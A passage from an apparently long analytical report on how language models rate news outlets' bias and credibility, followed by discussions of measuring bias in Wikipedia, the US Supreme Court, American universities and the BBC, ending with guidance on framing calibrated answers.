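Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet in their training text, much of which the models probably share. GPT-4o gave Reuters a score of 1.0, which Reuters may well deserve, but justified it by the outlet's reputation as "widely respected in the journalism community". The other eight models scored Reuters above 0.9 and gave similar reasons.

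The pattern is similar in Bangladesh. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) asked nine models from the same three companies about the country's 20 most popular news outlets. The average correlation was 0.72 between models and 0.45 with local journalism experts. With only 20 outlets, a single correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.74. The gap between the two averages is more informative than either figure alone, because it matches what Yang and Menczer found with thousands of sites.

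### Experts, Democrats and Republicans

An outlet can have different reputations among experts and among each party's voters, so it matters whose opinion the models repeat. Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* with 27 American and 20 German outlets. They sent 22,560 prompts to three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each prompt named an outlet and its country and asked for a rating of either its political bias or its credibility on a fixed scale. The prompts were in English or German, and some said "rate" while others asked for the model's opinion. The researchers sent each version ten times.

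They used Media Bias Fact Check for the expert ratings and surveys by AllSides and YouGov for American public opinion. These are the rank correlations for the American outlets, from the lowest of the three models to the highest:

| Compared with | Political lean | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias Fact Check | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Democrats | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Independents | 0.74 to 0.76 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
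| Republicans | 0.67 to 0.70 | −0.24 to −0.01 |

The models' credibility ratings matched the experts' far better than those of any group of voters. If the models were repeating a reputation, it was probably the one outlets have among people who write about the media. All the groups largely agree about which outlets are further left, so the correlations for political lean can't show whose view a model follows. The same is true in Germany, where the models' ratings of lean correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with those of every political camp.

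The match with the experts is much closer than the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found, probably in part because of the choice of outlets. Neves and colleagues used outlets that appear in national surveys and deliberately included good, middling and poor ones, which are easier to rank than thousands of mostly similar sites.

Memorisation may also explain some of this. GPT-OSS named AllSides or Media Bias Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama in 0.04%. A model that had memorised Media Bias Fact Check's labels would do extremely well on this test, but it would be giving users an expert rating without naming the source.

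Language and phrasing had little effect on how consistent or accurate the ratings were, but the choice of model mattered. Mixtral gave its most common answer to a prompt 98% of the time and GPT-OSS only 87%. Someone who asks GPT-OSS twice about the same newspaper may therefore get two different ratings.

### Remembering an outlet or assessing it

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) examined how models arrive at their ratings. Six models, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, were given the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rates reliable, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick marked about a third of those as unreliable.

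The researchers then gave two of the models only the web address, without the homepage. They scored the models by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses sites or flags the wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The homepage made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini's score, even though the prompt had told it to judge the outlet only by the page's contents.

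Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords to justify each rating. The keywords for reliable sites were about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, while those for unreliable sites included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". When the models had to pick out the words on the homepage that determined the rating, "local news" was common for reliable sites, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were common for unreliable ones. Keywords that only summarised the page were much the same for both kinds of site.

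The researchers conclude that the models may rely on associations between words instead of checking claims. They call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge created when plausible wording replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that language models complete patterns and don't form beliefs.

The keywords are weak evidence for either claim. The prompt asked for the rating first and the keywords afterwards, so a model could have produced them to fit a rating it had already given. Unreliable sites may also write about Trump and the "deep state" more often, in which case these words are useful but inconclusive clues. The test with web addresses is stronger evidence that the models rely on memory. Relying on memory isn't always a fault, since a librarian can call Reuters reliable without rereading it,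 but the librarian should be remembering its record of errors and corrections, not only that people respect it. Neither test can show which of these the models remember.

Ordinary people don't necessarily do better. Loru and colleagues had 50 people and a system of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents judge Italian news sites by following the same steps: choose five criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, then decide. On the 27 sites that both groups judged, the people's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site but also misjudged some reliable ones as unreliable. They usually ranked transparency about ownership among the three most important criteria, as a professional rater might, while the people gave more weight to tone and writing quality.

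Breaking the question into parts seems to help. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 where each outlet stood on 16 policy areas, such as abortion, taxes and gun rights. The prompts included Media Bias Fact Check's definitions of left and right in each area. A second program then learned to predict that organisation's label for the outlet (left, centre or right) from GPT-3.5's answers. Its predictions matched the label 93.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% when it used answers to the team's own, less systematic questions. When GPT-3.5 was asked for the label directly, it matched only 63.6% of the time.

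The comparison slightly favors the method, because the second program was trained on Media Bias Fact Check's labels and GPT-3.5 was not given them. Even with this method, GPT-3.5 was given only a web address, so it was recalling the outlet's positions, not examining them. But a user can check a statement about a newspaper's position on gun control more easily than a statement that it leans left.

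Giving models real articles had mixed results. Mujahid and colleagues showed them summaries of five articles from each outlet, one at a time, and took the majority answer. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68% on the outlet's factual reporting but fell from 87.4% to 75% on its lean. GPT-3.5 improved on both, and three smaller models got worse on both. The drop on lean is unsurprising because Braghieri and colleagues found that most of the variation in slant is between articles in the same outlet.

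### The same text under different names

A model that reads an article may still be influenced by who wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 assessments. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to an AI model, a person, or a person from China, France or the United States.

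When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pair of models. That figure is less impressive because the models were judging statements that they or similar models had written. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations.

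Some individual scores changed far more. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a defence of independent media 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 20% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that the statement conflicted with China's state-controlled media system. Grok 2 gave a proposal for universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because it did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale chose these cases as illustrations, so they are not typical, but they suggest that the models scored how well a statement fitted its author's expected views instead of how good it was.

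A chatbot asked to judge a Fox News article could partly be scoring how well the article fits Fox's reputation, as with the transcripts that name *Hannity*. Germani and Spitale's experiment doesn't establish this, because it named people and AI models as authors but never outlets.

### Why default ratings favour liberal outlets

Yang and Menczer looked for political bias in ratings of 2,683 sites whose audiences lean toward one American party. They subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating to see how much more or less favorable the model's was. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly more favorably than right-leaning ones. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no significant difference. The seven gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but the published test statistics don't give their size, and with this many sites even a small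 gap can be significant.

Adding one sentence to the prompt could change the ratings. When the prompt included "You identify as a Republican on the US political spectrum", all nine models favoured right-leaning sites. When "a Democrat" replaced "a Republican", all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites. With "an Independent", five models showed no significant bias and four still slightly favoured left-leaning sites. The "Independent" ratings also matched the experts' ratings better than the default ones did. An outlet's record doesn't change with the prompt, so the ratings depend on something besides that record. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics might therefore skew its ratings to suit that user.

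However, the role experiment doesn't show whether the default ratings are wrong. The liberal default may come from a bias the models share. Loru and colleagues also found that all six of their models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. They suggest that extreme rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training text, so a model may confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words. They don't attribute the errors to partisan preferences.

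Greater accuracy among the left-leaning outlets in these samples would not explain Yang and Menczer's result if experts also see the difference, because Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert ratings from the models' ratings. Experts do rate left-leaning sites higher on average in their data. Models that follow the experts only loosely would not produce the result either. Suppose experts give left-leaning sites an average of 0.8 and right-leaning ones 0.6. A model that only partly tracks these scores would tend to pull the two averages together, to perhaps 0.75 and 0.65. Compared with the experts, it would then favor right-leaning sites, which is the opposite of what Yang and Menczer found.

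Accuracy could still explain the result if the expert ratings don't fully measure it, for example because several of them also reward disclosures about owners and authors. Loru and colleagues' result is more open to this objection because NewsGuard's "reliable" category covers a wide range of scores, and the right-leaning sites in it may be closer to the bottom of that range.

Neves and colleagues suggest that models look left-leaning because they agree with experts, whose views of credibility are closer to those of Democrats. In their American data, Media Bias Fact Check's ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and −0.47 with Republicans'. A model whose ratings correlated at 0.8 with the experts', and which had no other lean, would show correlations of about 0.58 with Democrats' trust and −0.38 with Republicans'. The models' actual correlations were closer to zero for both parties,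 so the data on these 27 outlets show no sign of a Democratic lean beyond the experts' own. This check is rough because the prompts used a different scale for each comparison, and it doesn't test whether the experts are right.

There is some evidence that the experts are not just expressing one party's view. Yang and Menczer cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which people's ratings of news sources varied with their politics, but the two sides' combined ratings correlated strongly with the experts'. But both sides may have learned the same reputations.

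To separate bias from accuracy, researchers need a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from the rating companies. They could draw factual claims at random from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, because fact-checkers' own choices could favour one side. A politically balanced panel could then check the claims with the outlets' names removed. If a model's ratings followed the error rates the panel found, accuracy would explain them better than bias. Bias would be the better explanation if the model gave different ratings to outlets with equal error rates.

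Invented outlets would make another good test, because they have no reputation. A researcher could describe two imaginary newspapers with the same number of errors and corrections, one conservative and one liberal, and ask a model to rate both. Any consistent difference in the ratings would have to come from the newspapers' politics.

### What web search changes

Most of these audits tested what models learned in training, not what they find online. A web search could correct an out-of-date reputation, such as the one CBS News had before its change of ownership. It could also lead a chatbot to AllSides or Media Bias Fact Check, and the chatbot would then be passing on expert ratings without reading the outlet's own coverage.

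Models don't always search when they can. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, an earlier version of their study, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini and GPT agents tools for searching the web and downloading pages, and asked them to rate 71 outlets. The researchers told the agents not to use prior knowledge or look up existing ratings. Gemini searched the web for 23% of the outlets and GPT for 20%. Gemini examined specific articles for 21% and GPT for 33%, so both agents rated most outlets without looking closely at their reporting.

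Chatbots that search the web may cite only a few pages. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of traditional search results. Grok cited no websites in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%. The AI products' sources were no more credible or politically neutral than those of the traditional engines. The queries covered many topics, including sport and celebrities, so the figures may differ for questions about news outlets.

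Search also gives dishonest publishers another way to influence chatbots. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could influence what models learn by creating fake websites that review news sources. Those websites could influence a chatbot more quickly if they appeared in its search results.

### Little-known outlets

For a small local paper or a new website, a model may have neither evidence nor a reputation to repeat. In Yang and Menczer's audit, models answered −1 more often for less popular sites. Among models from the same company, larger ones did so more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. The researchers checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that some models rated sites they couldn't identify and others confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine models attributed aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, to the Animal Legal Defense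 Fund.

The prompt in that audit allowed a model to say it had no knowledge. A user who asks "Is my local paper biased?" does not offer that option, so a chatbot may be more likely to guess. Mujahid and colleagues found that their method was also less accurate for less popular outlets and for those outside the United States.

An AI can assess an outlet that has no established reputation by reading its articles. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that isn't given the outlet's name. It uses Llama 3.3 70B to check each article for false claims, political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, with Google searches as evidence for the factual check. Recent articles count more. An article from year *y* has a weight of 1/(*r* − *y* + 1), where *r* is the year of the outlet's newest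 article. A simple decision tree then rates the outlet's credibility as low, medium or high.

The researchers tested the system on 60 sites with articles published after Llama 3.3's release. Half of the sites did not exist at that time. The system agreed with Media Bias Fact Check on 92% of the 60. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had to answer from its own knowledge, agreed on 56%, where random guessing would get 33%. The comparison favored the system because its decision tree had learned from Media Bias Fact Check's ratings of 240 other sites. Still, the result suggests that a system can assess an unfamiliar outlet from its articles without knowing its reputation.

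None of these audits covers a model released in late 2026. The newest model tested is GPT-5.5, and most of the others date from 2024 or 2025. Yang and Menczer found that larger models and one built for reasoning were not reliably better at this task, though newer models may recognize more outlets and search more carefully.

A system that reads articles also needs enough of them. Eldifrawi and colleagues found no errors among test sites with eight or more articles, and they recommend using more than eight recent ones. The only Fox News article in their data was neutral and accurate, so the system rated the outlet as highly credible, while Media Bias Fact Check rates its credibility as low.

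## Courts, universities, Wikipedia and public broadcasters

People also ask chatbots whether Wikipedia, the US Supreme Court, universities and the BBC are biased. A chatbot can still report their reputations, pass on expert ratings, cite measurements or set out the views without giving a verdict, but it needs different baselines from those used for newspapers. Measuring a newspaper's distance from the centre of Congress makes some sense, but judges are supposed to follow the law and professors to grade students on their work.

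### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors aim for what they call a neutral point of view. Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, scored about 28,000 of its articles on US politics by their use of the partisan phrases that Gentzkow and Shapiro had found in the 2005 Congressional Record. In Wikipedia's earliest years, the average article leaned Democratic. By 2011 the average was close to the middle, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2012).

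Little of this change came from revisions to older articles. Most articles were slanted when first written and changed only mildly afterwards, and the average moved because newer articles leaned the other way. If an article on gun control scores −4 and one on taxes scores +4, their average is zero, but someone who reads only one of them gets a slanted account. A chatbot could correctly call Wikipedia neutral on average and still mislead a user about the article they have open.

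*Do Experts or Crowd-based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu's later comparison of Wikipedia with Encyclopædia Britannica, avoids this problem by using two scores. Slant is negative for Democratic wording and positive for Republican wording, while bias is how far the slant is from zero in either direction. infoDOCKET's *Harvard Business School Working Paper on Bias in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica* (2015) reports that 73% of the Wikipedia articles contained partisan phrases, compared with 34% of Britannica's. A longer article has more chances to include such a phrase, so these percentages alone don't show that Britannica's sentences are more neutral.

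In a more recent report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2024) measured how positively or negatively Wikipedia articles mention 1,628 political terms. Articles tended to mention left-leaning US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors and journalists in more positive language than right-leaning ones. Rozado found no such pattern for British members of Parliament or American think tanks, according to the summary in RealClearInvestigations' *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024).

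Rozado uses equal warmth toward both sides as the baseline. That is a fair starting point, but an accurate article about a senator who took bribes will contain more negative words than one about a senator who did not. Such differences should mostly cancel out over hundreds of politicians unless one party's members behaved worse, and partisans disagree about whether they did. Comparing politicians with similar records would be a better test.

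Responding to the report in Wikipedia's own community newspaper, the Signpost, Bayer (2024) answers the title question of *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* with "Perhaps" and describes ample quantitative evidence for a "mild to moderate" lean to the left. Rozado acknowledges that some reports have found Wikipedia content biased against left-of-centre politicians.

Another approach is to count the news outlets that editors cite. AllSides quotes an analysis of articles on American politicians that found 33,000 citations of left-wing sources by AllSides' ratings and 44,000 by Media Bias Fact Check's. Both sets of ratings put citations of right-wing sources below 10,000, so the choice of rater affects the size of the imbalance but not its direction. Editors who picked sources only for reliability might still cite more left-leaning sites, because experts rate those sites as more reliable on average.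 Critics could answer that editors' judgments of reliability are partisan. Rozado cites research on Wikipedia's arbitration of disputes that found favouritism toward left-of-centre viewpoints.

Developers commonly train chatbots on Wikipedia, so a chatbot's answer about whether Wikipedia is biased is not independent of Wikipedia. The Manhattan Institute (2024) reports that some of the same associations appear in OpenAI's language models and suggests they may have come from Wikipedia. The models could also have learned them from the newspapers that Wikipedia's editors read.

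### The Supreme Court

CAFE, a legal commentary site, suggests that people who call the Supreme Court political usually mean both that the justices work backwards from the result they want and that the speaker dislikes that result. Over 70% of Democrats disapprove of the Court, compared with 26% of Republicans, so its reputation differs by party, as do those of CNN and Fox News.

Expert ratings of justices include the Segal–Cover scores, which *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) describes. Researchers derive these scores from newspaper editorials about a nominee, on a scale from 0 (unanimously conservative) to 1 (unanimously liberal). Because the editorials appear before the nominee joins the Court, the scores aren't based on the justice's votes there. But editorial writers care more about civil rights than about tax law, and a justice's score stays the same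 even if the justice's views change.

The best-known measurement, the Martin-Quinn score, uses the votes themselves. For justice *j* in case *k*, the chance of voting with the majority is

P = Φ(*α*ₖ + *β*ₖ*θ*ⱼ)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. The justice's position is *θ*. The number *β* describes how sharply the case divides justices along the line, and *α* covers whatever else draws votes to the majority. Suppose *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.5. A justice at 3.1 then has a 97% chance of joining the majority, one at 0.3 has a 67% chance, and one at −4.2 has a 4% chance. If *β* were zero, all three would have a 62% chance, and the case would reveal nothing about their positions. The model looks for the values that best fit all the votes, and lets each justice drift smoothly over time.

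Nobody has to decide in advance which votes are liberal. That partly answers a complaint from Robert Jackson, a justice in the 1940s and early 1950s. Ho's *New Measurement Technologies* quotes him as calling it "a rather naive standard" to label judges liberal whenever they vote for the defendant.

*Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson, 2025) gives these figures for the term that ended in mid-2025. Unlike the Martin-Quinn scores, the shares of liberal votes require someone to label each outcome.

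| Justice | Martin-Quinn score | Liberal votes, all cases | Liberal votes, divided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | −4.19 | 71% | 84% |
| Jackson | −2.80 | 73% | 88% |
| Kagan | −1.85 | 64% | 72% |
| Roberts | 0.33 | 48% | 44% |
| Barrett | 0.53 | 46% | 41% |
| Kavanaugh | 0.56 | 45% | 38% |
| Gorsuch | 1.10 | 46% | 39% |
| Alito | 2.53 | 33% | 16% |
| Thomas | 3.11 | 34% | 19% |

Zero on the Martin-Quinn scale does not mean a neutral reading of the law, so the fact that Sotomayor is further from zero than Thomas does not make her more biased. Ho and Quinn (2010), in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, warn against taking the distances between scores literally or comparing scores carelessly across periods.

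The model also can't show what the line represents. Epstein and colleagues write that researchers must decide for themselves whether a voting pattern reflects ideology. On the Norwegian Supreme Court, the same kind of analysis found that judges disagree about how far to defer to the government, not about left and right. In Estonia, judges divided over the proper scope of constitutional remedies.

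The left-right reading of the US justices fits informed commentary, but a legal philosophy could produce the same votes as a political preference. A justice who thinks the Constitution protects only the rights that people recognised when they ratified it would disagree in many cases with one who thinks its broad phrases should grow with society. The first would usually be on the conservative side, even if neither cared who won. Presidents also choose nominees partly for their philosophies, so a link between a justice's votes and the appointing president's party doesn't show whether philosophy or politics explains the votes.

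The link between Supreme Court justices' votes and the party of the president who appointed them has become very strong. In the 1954 term, Republican appointees cast liberal votes in 69% of divided cases and Democratic appointees in 57%. In the 2024 term, the figures were 32% and 81%, a gap of 49 points. But 42% of that term's cases were unanimous, and when they are included, the gap between the two groups' average shares of liberal votes falls to about 27 points.

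The most informative cases are those in which a justice's legal philosophy and politics favor different outcomes. KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026) quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson on the relevant standard, which is that the justices must stick to "the principles and the rules that we apply in every case". To test this, a researcher would look for the same legal question with the parties reversed, such as a limit on presidential power under a Democrat and then under a Republican. A justice who switched sides without a legal reason would be showing partisanship. The Martin-Quinn scores don't include the justices' reasons, and they leave out the many emergency orders that the Court issues without hearing argument.

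An even split of outcomes also doesn't show that the Court is neutral. Liberal results made up 52% of its decisions in the 2024 term, close to the average of 51% since 1953. But if conservative lawyers bring more ambitious cases because they expect to win, a Court that has moved right could still reject half of them.

The choice of denominator also matters for the Supreme Court. In the 2025 term, according to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*, the six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic ones in 13 of 57 decisions. That is 23% of all decisions but 81% of those decided 6–3. The justices were unanimous in 23 decisions (40%). From 2020 to 2024, by SCOTUSblog's count, nearly 14% of decisions split along ideological lines. A chatbot can say that such splits have become more common while making clear that they are a minority of the Court's decisions.

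### Universities

Professors in the United States lean left. *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviews 24 studies, and all but one found more liberals than conservatives. The exception was a Florida survey that the state's faculty union had told members to ignore. The review was written for Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints on campus. The size of the imbalance is much less certain. Estimates of the ratio of liberals to conservatives range from 2:1 to 82:1, and the most rigorous studies tend to find smaller ratios.

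Ratios exaggerate small changes when one group is tiny. The 82 to 1 ratio comes from a 2022 survey at Harvard in which 1% of respondents called themselves conservative. By 2025 that share was 10%, the liberal share was 63%, and the ratio had fallen to about 6 to 1. Ratios also leave out everyone in between. In a survey of more than 20,000 faculty, weighted to represent full-time teachers of undergraduates at four-year colleges, 60% were liberal or far left, 28% middle of the road and 12% conservative.

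The ratio of Democrats to Republicans also depends on which professors are counted. Times Higher Education's *Democrats 'far outnumber' Republicans in social sciences* describes a study of five subjects at 40 leading universities, which found 11.5 registered Democrats for every Republican. The ratio was 4.5 in economics and 33.5 in history. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) covered all subjects at the flagship public universities of 33 states and found that 41% of faculty were Democrats and 12% Republicans, or about 3.4 to 1. The rest belonged to neither party or did not appear on the voter rolls.

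Studies of political donors show a larger partisan imbalance among faculty. Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left'* (2026) applies a finding by the political scientist David Primo about professors who donate to professors in general. In Baum and colleagues' data, 40% of Democratic faculty donate, compared with 27% of Republican faculty, so counting only donors would raise the ratio of Democrats to Republicans from 3.4 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

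These figures don't measure how professors' politics affect their work. *Partisan Grading* (Bar and Zussman, 2012) used voter registration to identify Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university and compared their grading, using data from 2000 to 2004. Republicans gave more very low grades (6.2% were C− or below, against 4.0% for Democrats) and more A+ grades (8% against 3.5%), according to Hot Air's *Do Republican and Democratic professors grade differently?* (2011). Both groups gave Black students lower average grades than white students, by 0.42 grade points among Republicans and 0.27 among Democrats.

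Professors' politics can correlate with how they grade. According to Inside Higher Ed, the researchers used admission test scores to rule out the possibility that one party's professors had better students. But they could not tell which professors graded correctly. Republicans may have marked Black students too harshly, Democrats may have marked them too generously, or both. Determining which side was biased would require a baseline, such as other graders marking the same papers with the names removed.

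The study also didn't test the usual conservative complaint, that liberal professors mark down conservative students. *Grading Papers* (al-Gharbi, 2019) discusses a survey of more than 7,200 undergraduates in which liberal students had closer relationships with faculty than conservative students did, and the two groups' grades differed. Bias could cause such a gap, but so could differences in the students' preparation or choice of courses.

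Baum and colleagues tested a stronger charge, that professors turn students into liberals. At one selective flagship university, the share of students who called themselves liberal rose from 61% to 69% during college. Liberal students also took more courses with Democratic instructors, which could make the instructors look responsible for the shift, so the researchers compared students who took the same course when instructors of different parties happened to be teaching it. Taking 3.2 more courses with Democrats lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat by 0.4 percentage points, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers ruled out, with 95% confidence, an increase in that chance of more than 0.46 points.

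Democratic instructors were also no more likely than others teaching the same course to put liberal topics in its description or assign textbooks on them. The researchers could not hear how instructors discussed those topics in class. Their design also can't measure the effect of attending a liberal university as a whole. But the result is good evidence against the claim that individual Democratic professors convert their students.

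There is less evidence on hiring. Shaw and Siddiqi note that an imbalance doesn't by itself show discrimination, because liberals may be more drawn to academic careers. The imbalance doesn't rule out discrimination either, and academics choose their own colleagues. A better test would be to send hiring committees matched applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's politics. Shaw and Siddiqi also cite work suggesting that political values can influence each stage of research, including which questions scholars ask. Party registration data can't show how often this happens, or whether reviewers who share the researcher's politics would catch it.

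Staff members' politics affect an institution's output only if the staff have discretion, use it to favour their side, and face no effective check. Supreme Court justices have wide discretion in the hardest cases and no higher court to correct them, and the party that appointed them strongly predicts their votes. An instructor teaching a set course to students who already have opinions has less influence. If a user asks whether a university is biased, a chatbot can cite the professors' politics as a reason to look for bias in grading or hiring, but it needs evidence from the grades or hiring decisions to say there is bias.

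### The BBC

In late October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a documentary about Donald Trump. It joined two parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, so that he seemed to tell supporters that he would walk with them to the Capitol and that "we fight like hell". According to a leaked memorandum quoted by the political blog Guido Fawkes, the first part came 15 minutes into the speech and the second 54 minutes in. LBC notes that Trump had also spoken of protesting "peacefully and patriotically".

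Michael Prescott, who advised the BBC's editorial standards committee until June 2025, wrote the memorandum. The Daily Telegraph published it between 3 and 6 November that year. According to DW, Prescott also criticised the BBC's coverage of immigration, racism, history and transgender issues, and BBC Arabic's reporting on Gaza. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned. Byline Times (2025) reports that Trump threatened to sue for a billion dollars and that the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, apologised for an "error of judgment".

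A chatbot can be direct about the edit of Trump's speech because anyone can compare the programme with a recording. Scoop's *Dangerous Edits* quotes a BBC executive, Jonathan Munro, defending the edit as "normal practice to edit speeches into short form clips". Shortening a speech is normal, but this edit created a sentence that Trump did not say.

The edit is weak evidence about whether the BBC leans left. CJR's *The Plan to Bring Down a Giant* describes the memorandum as alleging systemic liberal bias. Prescott was more careful in his evidence to members of Parliament, in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025). He said he did not think the BBC was institutionally biased, but that the errors he had seen seemed to have "systemic causes".

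One serious error can be evidence that an outlet's editorial checks are weak. Prescott said all BBC bulletins had reported for 12 hours that insurers charged people from ethnic minorities higher prices solely because of their ethnicity. David Grossman, a journalist who reviewed coverage for the committee, found the story untrue. If several editors approved a false story, the BBC's checks were probably weak, but weak checks can let through errors that favour either side.

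Showing a political pattern requires knowing how often the errors occur and whom they hurt. Suppose a broadcaster makes 40 serious errors in a year, 20 unfair to the left and 20 unfair to the right. A critic could list ten that hurt the right, and every item would be true. If the critic instead drew ten of the 40 at random, there would be less than a 1% chance that nine or more hurt the same side, so a random sample that lopsided would be strong evidence of a lean.

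Prescott told the committee that he had deliberately highlighted problems because the memorandum was a private "call to action", so his examples were not a random sample. One MP pointed out that Prescott had left out that Grossman's report described the BBC's US election coverage as "generally excellent". Prescott replied that Grossman was being polite and had still found many specific faults. Caroline Daniel, the other outside adviser, thought the BBC took impartiality very seriously, and noted that its staff make decisions about it across thousands of hours of coverage.

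Ball's *Michael Prescott himself doctored Trump quote in his anti-BBC report* found that the memorandum also contained an edited quotation from the speech, which made Trump seem more benign than he was. One misleading edit doesn't prove that Prescott was for Trump or that the BBC was against him. Prescott told MPs that he couldn't think of anything he agreed with Trump about. Critics also pointed to Prescott's reported friendship with Robbie Gibb, a BBC board member. Like professors' party registration, the friendship is a reason to check claims but doesn't refute them.

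The dispute was partly about whether coverage should be balanced between the candidates or proportionate to what each had done. Prescott had expected the BBC to follow the documentary with an equally tough programme about Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent. An MP objected that Harris had played no part in the Capitol riot.

Regulators' findings usually concern single programmes too. screenpower's *This BBC scandal is different* notes that Ofcom, the British media regulator, had recently sanctioned the BBC for "significant failings" in a documentary about Gaza. That ruling is more authoritative than a leaked memorandum, but it adds only one more incident and doesn't show how often such failings occur.

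The BBC's thematic reviews come closer to measuring a pattern because they examine its coverage of a whole subject, such as immigration. One on taxes and public spending recommended that interviewers ask guests who want more spending how they would pay for it. Regularly failing to ask this helps supporters of higher spending, just as never asking advocates of tax cuts what spending they would cut helps those advocates. A researcher could count how often interviewers leave out each question in a random sample of interviews, much as Groseclose and Milyo counted citations on NPR and PBS.

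## What a calibrated answer looks like

Most people who ask a chatbot whether a newspaper is biased want a few sentences. In that space, the chatbot can define "biased", give a verdict and say how confident it is, cite the best evidence and its baseline, report the strongest contrary evidence, and suggest what to do with the result. The sample answers below are invented but cite real studies.

### Building the answer

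A chatbot could ask what the user means by "biased", but naming the most likely meaning ("if you mean political lean") and answering that is usually faster. Careless wording can make an answer less accurate even when the evidence is good. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards for AI systems, discusses the sentence "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of height but not of volume. It suggests giving each interpretation an accuracy score from 0 to 1, weighted by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way.

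Suppose 60% of users take "the Times is biased" to mean that the paper gets facts wrong, and 40% that it leans left. If the first claim scores 0.2 on the evidence and the second scores 0.9, the sentence scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. "The Times' news pages lean left" has only the second meaning, so it scores 0.9 on the same evidence.

An AI should give its verdict early and state how confident it is. On questions that experts can't settle, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident statements but allow suitably cautious ones. For example, they would object to a flat claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but not to a statement that it doesn't seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people disagree. They also warn that users may ignore constant caveats, as they ignore terms of service, so one caveat about the evidence on the newspaper in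 question is more useful than several about media bias in general.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025). The toolkit says that a good answer to a news question is accurate, gives context, separates opinion from fact and cites sources that users can check. Context includes how certain a claim is, as well as important opposing views and how strong they are. A chatbot that reports contrary evidence should therefore say how much weight that evidence deserves.

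The guide grew out of a test in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that almost half the answers had at least one significant problem, and a third had serious problems with their sources. The answers date from mid-2025, and the EBU had already seen improvement since an earlier BBC study.

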